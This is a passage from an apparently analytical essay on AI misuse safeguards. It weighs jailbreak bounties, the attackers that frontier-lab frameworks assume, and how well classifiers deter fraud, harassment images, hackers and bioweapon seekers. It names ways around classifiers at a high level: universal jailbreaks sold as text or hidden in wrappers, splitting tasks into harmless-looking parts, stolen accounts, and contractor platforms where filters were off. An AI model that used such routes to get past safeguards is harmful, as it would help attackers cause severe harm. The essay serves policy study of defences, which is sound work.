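In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who fixed the problem within a month would have been in time. But Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or can act quickly. Hacking can be quick. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours.

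Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 makes a similar case for a real model, Claude Opus 4.6. It assumes that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a known biological weapon. A jailbreak that soon stops working, or makes the answers much worse, would be of little use to them. Anthropic therefore worries most about an effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find online. The company said it knew of no such jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Its bounty programme and outside testers had found others privately, and these took longer to fix than the company had hoped.

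Anthropic thinks it unlikely that such an attacker would buy a jailbreak on the black market. The seller would need customers who wouldn't report the jailbreak for the bounty of up to $45,000. The attacker would have to be one of those customers and would risk detection during the purchase. The maximum bounty is also more than the budget of the novice in the hypothetical safety case.

This argument works better for a jailbreak sold as text than for one hidden in a wrapper. A wrapper's customers never see the prompt, so they can't submit it for the bounty. Anthropic's investigators had found no universal jailbreaks in private channels, but the company acknowledges that they may not have gotten into the right ones. It also looks for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty, since hackers would then have a reason to sell them instead of reporting them.

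### The attackers companies assume

Safety frameworks mostly concern rare, severe harm, and an ordinary romance scam falls well below their thresholds. The 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set thresholds at which particular abilities would pose a severe risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* currently covers only catastrophic outcomes involving chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same focus on high-severity or extreme risks.

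Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. The High threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns help that lets novices create known threats, compared with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

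That baseline makes u larger than it would be if OpenAI compared the model with what attackers can use today. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity uses current tools. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone knew about the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Today's tools are the better comparison for deciding what one company's classifier should block, though the 2021 baseline is useful for measuring how much AI has helped attackers overall.

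The table compares the assumed attackers with the most similar people on record. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

| Source | Assumed attacker or ability | Harm | Closest people on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Novice acting alone with under $30,000 | Large-scale harm, unspecified | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individual or small group with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological weapon | None |
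| Anthropic, CB-2 | Moderately resourced group, perhaps with experts | Novel chemical or biological weapon | State-linked scientists, with no known intent to harm |
| OpenAI, High for cybersecurity | Someone using AI to expand hacking operations | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Data extortionist and suspected state groups |
| OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity | Someone with a model that needs no guidance at each step | New attacks on many well-protected systems | None outside tests |

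The frameworks describe documented hackers much better than people who buy jailbreaks. Most known customers of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fall far below the frameworks' thresholds. The thresholds can still be right, because they are meant to prevent disasters that haven't happened yet. But a company can't use sales of these chatbots to show that its biology classifier is necessary, and a lack of biological attacks doesn't show that it has fraud under control.

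Companies also pursue people whom their strictest classifiers don't target, as Anthropic's misuse reports show.

### People seeking mass-casualty weapons

Anthropic gives priority to biological weapons mainly because a single successful attack could start a pandemic. Its February risk report adds that biological attacks may come without warning and are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. It ranks chemical weapons lower because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a comparable catastrophe, which would give the authorities time to notice.

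Classifiers are also unusually well suited to this threat. When a novice needs help for months, the classifier has many chances to interrupt the project. Novices also can't easily tell whether a degraded answer is wrong.

The weakness of this position is that both N and u are guesses. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI did not help more novices finish the central tasks. In Anthropic's trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, but everyone made critical mistakes.

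Newer models make a very small u harder to justify. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In June, Anthropic had already said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

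Substitutes could eventually undermine the case for strict biology classifiers. In the invented example, the biology classifier remains more valuable than the fraud classifier until 99 percent of the attackers it blocks can find an equal substitute. This could happen quickly if someone published an open-weight model with the same abilities, because every attacker could then use it.

The classifier must also cover every way of reaching the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback, a large gap that the company disclosed in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Applying for a contractor job might have been a better way to get unfiltered answers than buying a jailbreak, because many of the vendors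 that vetted these people could not have screened out even a novice seeking a weapon.

That gap is a reason to vet people more carefully rather than weaken the classifier. A strict biology classifier is worth having as long as no open-weight model is comparable to the model it protects and its developers keep narrowing it so that it blocks fewer ordinary biologists.

### High-volume abuse and harassment

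Hughes and colleagues give different advice, which they summarise as "don't panic". They want companies to keep working on guardrails because these make abuse by unskilled people more expensive, even when a determined person can get around them.

A small extra cost can stop a scheme that earns very little per attempt. Suppose a spammer spends four cents on each web page and earns five. A safeguard that adds two cents to the cost of each page makes the scheme unprofitable, even if it never blocks the spammer completely. The same two cents would not deter a ransomware group, which earns far more per attack.

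Hughes and colleagues consider harassment the most urgent concern, particularly the mass production of sexual images of women without their consent. In early 2026, untrained users could make such images with xAI's Grok image generator, which was built into the social network X. This led to a public scandal and calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues say far fewer people would use a model this way if jailbreaking it took real effort.

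The harm-averted rule helps explain why harassment differs from fraud. A scammer who gets a well-written message still has to find a victim and collect the money, so u may be small. Someone who gets a fake nude image has everything needed to humiliate the victim, so u can be close to one. Many of these users also act on impulse and may give up after a refusal. In the invented example, this makes the image classifier more valuable than even the one against mass attacks, though any price on such harm is arbitrary.

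Hughes and colleagues admit that guardrails won't deter motivated attackers. A specialist can retrain an open-weight image model and sell the results to people who could not have made them themselves. A classifier also can't help if the company that owns the model doesn't want to install it. Hughes and colleagues recommend regulating the business models and incentives of both these sellers and companies that tacitly encourage abuse.

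The argument for using classifiers to add friction is much stronger for images than for fraud, because a classifier can often recognise a request to undress a real person, while most of a scammer's requests look ordinary. Limits on new accounts and automated use would slow spammers with less harm to legitimate users than classifiers would cause.

### Skilled intruders

Skilled hackers used to be a poor target for classifiers because a chatbot could do little that they couldn't do themselves. But OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A capable group could use such a model to attack many more targets at once, which would raise both u and H.

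Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 already reflect this concern, because they block the search for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find.

Skilled intruders are also the people most likely to defeat a classifier. They can write a jailbreak, split a task into innocent-looking parts, steal an approved account or run an open-weight model. Security staff who obey the rules don't use these workarounds, so they lose a tool.

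But a classifier that stops only a few of these groups can still be worthwhile. In the invented example, the classifier stops one group in five and half of those find a substitute, yet it still averts $10 million in harm. It can also delay attackers. If open-weight models take another 4 to 13 months to match the restricted model, defenders can use the restricted model during those months to find and fix flaws. The delay is worth much less if defenders don't get access to the model or don't install the fixes.

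Strict classifiers therefore make sense for the most advanced hacking help, if approved defenders can get that help quickly, but they make little sense for help that an ordinary scanner already gives. Companies also can't rely on the one-month response to a new jailbreak that the hypothetical developer used against slow weapons projects, because a hacker could finish within a day.

### Accounts, payments and defenders

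The last option is to put more effort into controls that don't depend on a model's refusal. None of these sources argues for abandoning classifiers, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a strong case for helping defenders. OpenAI says defenders have a temporary advantage, which it calls a "defender's window". It wants governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control, and to deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

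A repaired system is safer no matter which model the attacker uses. Clymer and colleagues likewise treat society's resilience as an alternative to safeguards on the model, because it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. In the invented fraud example, AI adds $5 million to total losses. If banks cut that $5 million by 10 percent, they would save $500,000, while the classifier would save $300,000. The banks' work would also protect people from fraudsters who use open-weight models.

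Account controls have a similar advantage over classifiers when requests look innocent. For example, the dating-app studio's prompts looked harmless, but it sent them in bulk through resold access. Hughes and colleagues note that police could also monitor offenders through mainstream chatbots. Driving a fraud group to a private model could slow it down but also make it harder to find.

These controls are weakest against biological weapons. Protecting people from a pathogen takes longer than patching a web server, and a novice seeking a weapon may use their real identity and have a clean payment record, so account checks can miss them. Those checks also don't apply to people who run models on their own computers.

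Account security, payment controls and support for defenders deserve more effort than content classifiers in stopping fraud and stolen access. Classifiers matter more for biological weapons because other defences are so limited.

### A control for each group of buyers

Some of the people below are only possible buyers, because no record shows them paying for a jailbreak.

| Group | Control most likely to affect it | Main limit |
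|---|---|---|
| Curious novices who buy criminal chatbots | Warnings in search results and action against sellers | Free uncensored models remain available |
| Fraud groups | Account investigations, tips from messaging companies and bank controls | Requests look ordinary, and groups can replace accounts |
| People who make sexual images of real people | Strict image classifiers on mainstream services | Specialists can use local models |
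| People who use local models to make child abuse material | Police investigations and reports from platforms where they share it | Private use is hard to detect |
| Bargain hunters and people in excluded countries | Better protection of keys, and payment and identity checks | Checks also exclude some legitimate users |
| Companies that collect answers for training | Detection of coordinated accounts and attempts to extract a model's abilities | Relays mix their requests with other customers' |
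| Skilled intruders | Fast repair of software flaws, with strict classifiers on the most advanced hacking help | Stolen accounts and improving open-weight models |
| State hacking groups | Stronger defences at likely targets, and shared intelligence about accounts | They have the money and staff to build their own tools |
| People seeking biological weapons | Strict biology classifiers on every route to the model, with careful vetting for exemptions | A comparable open-weight model would bypass both |
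| Professionals whose legitimate work classifiers block | Quick approval for less restricted models | Approved accounts attract thieves |
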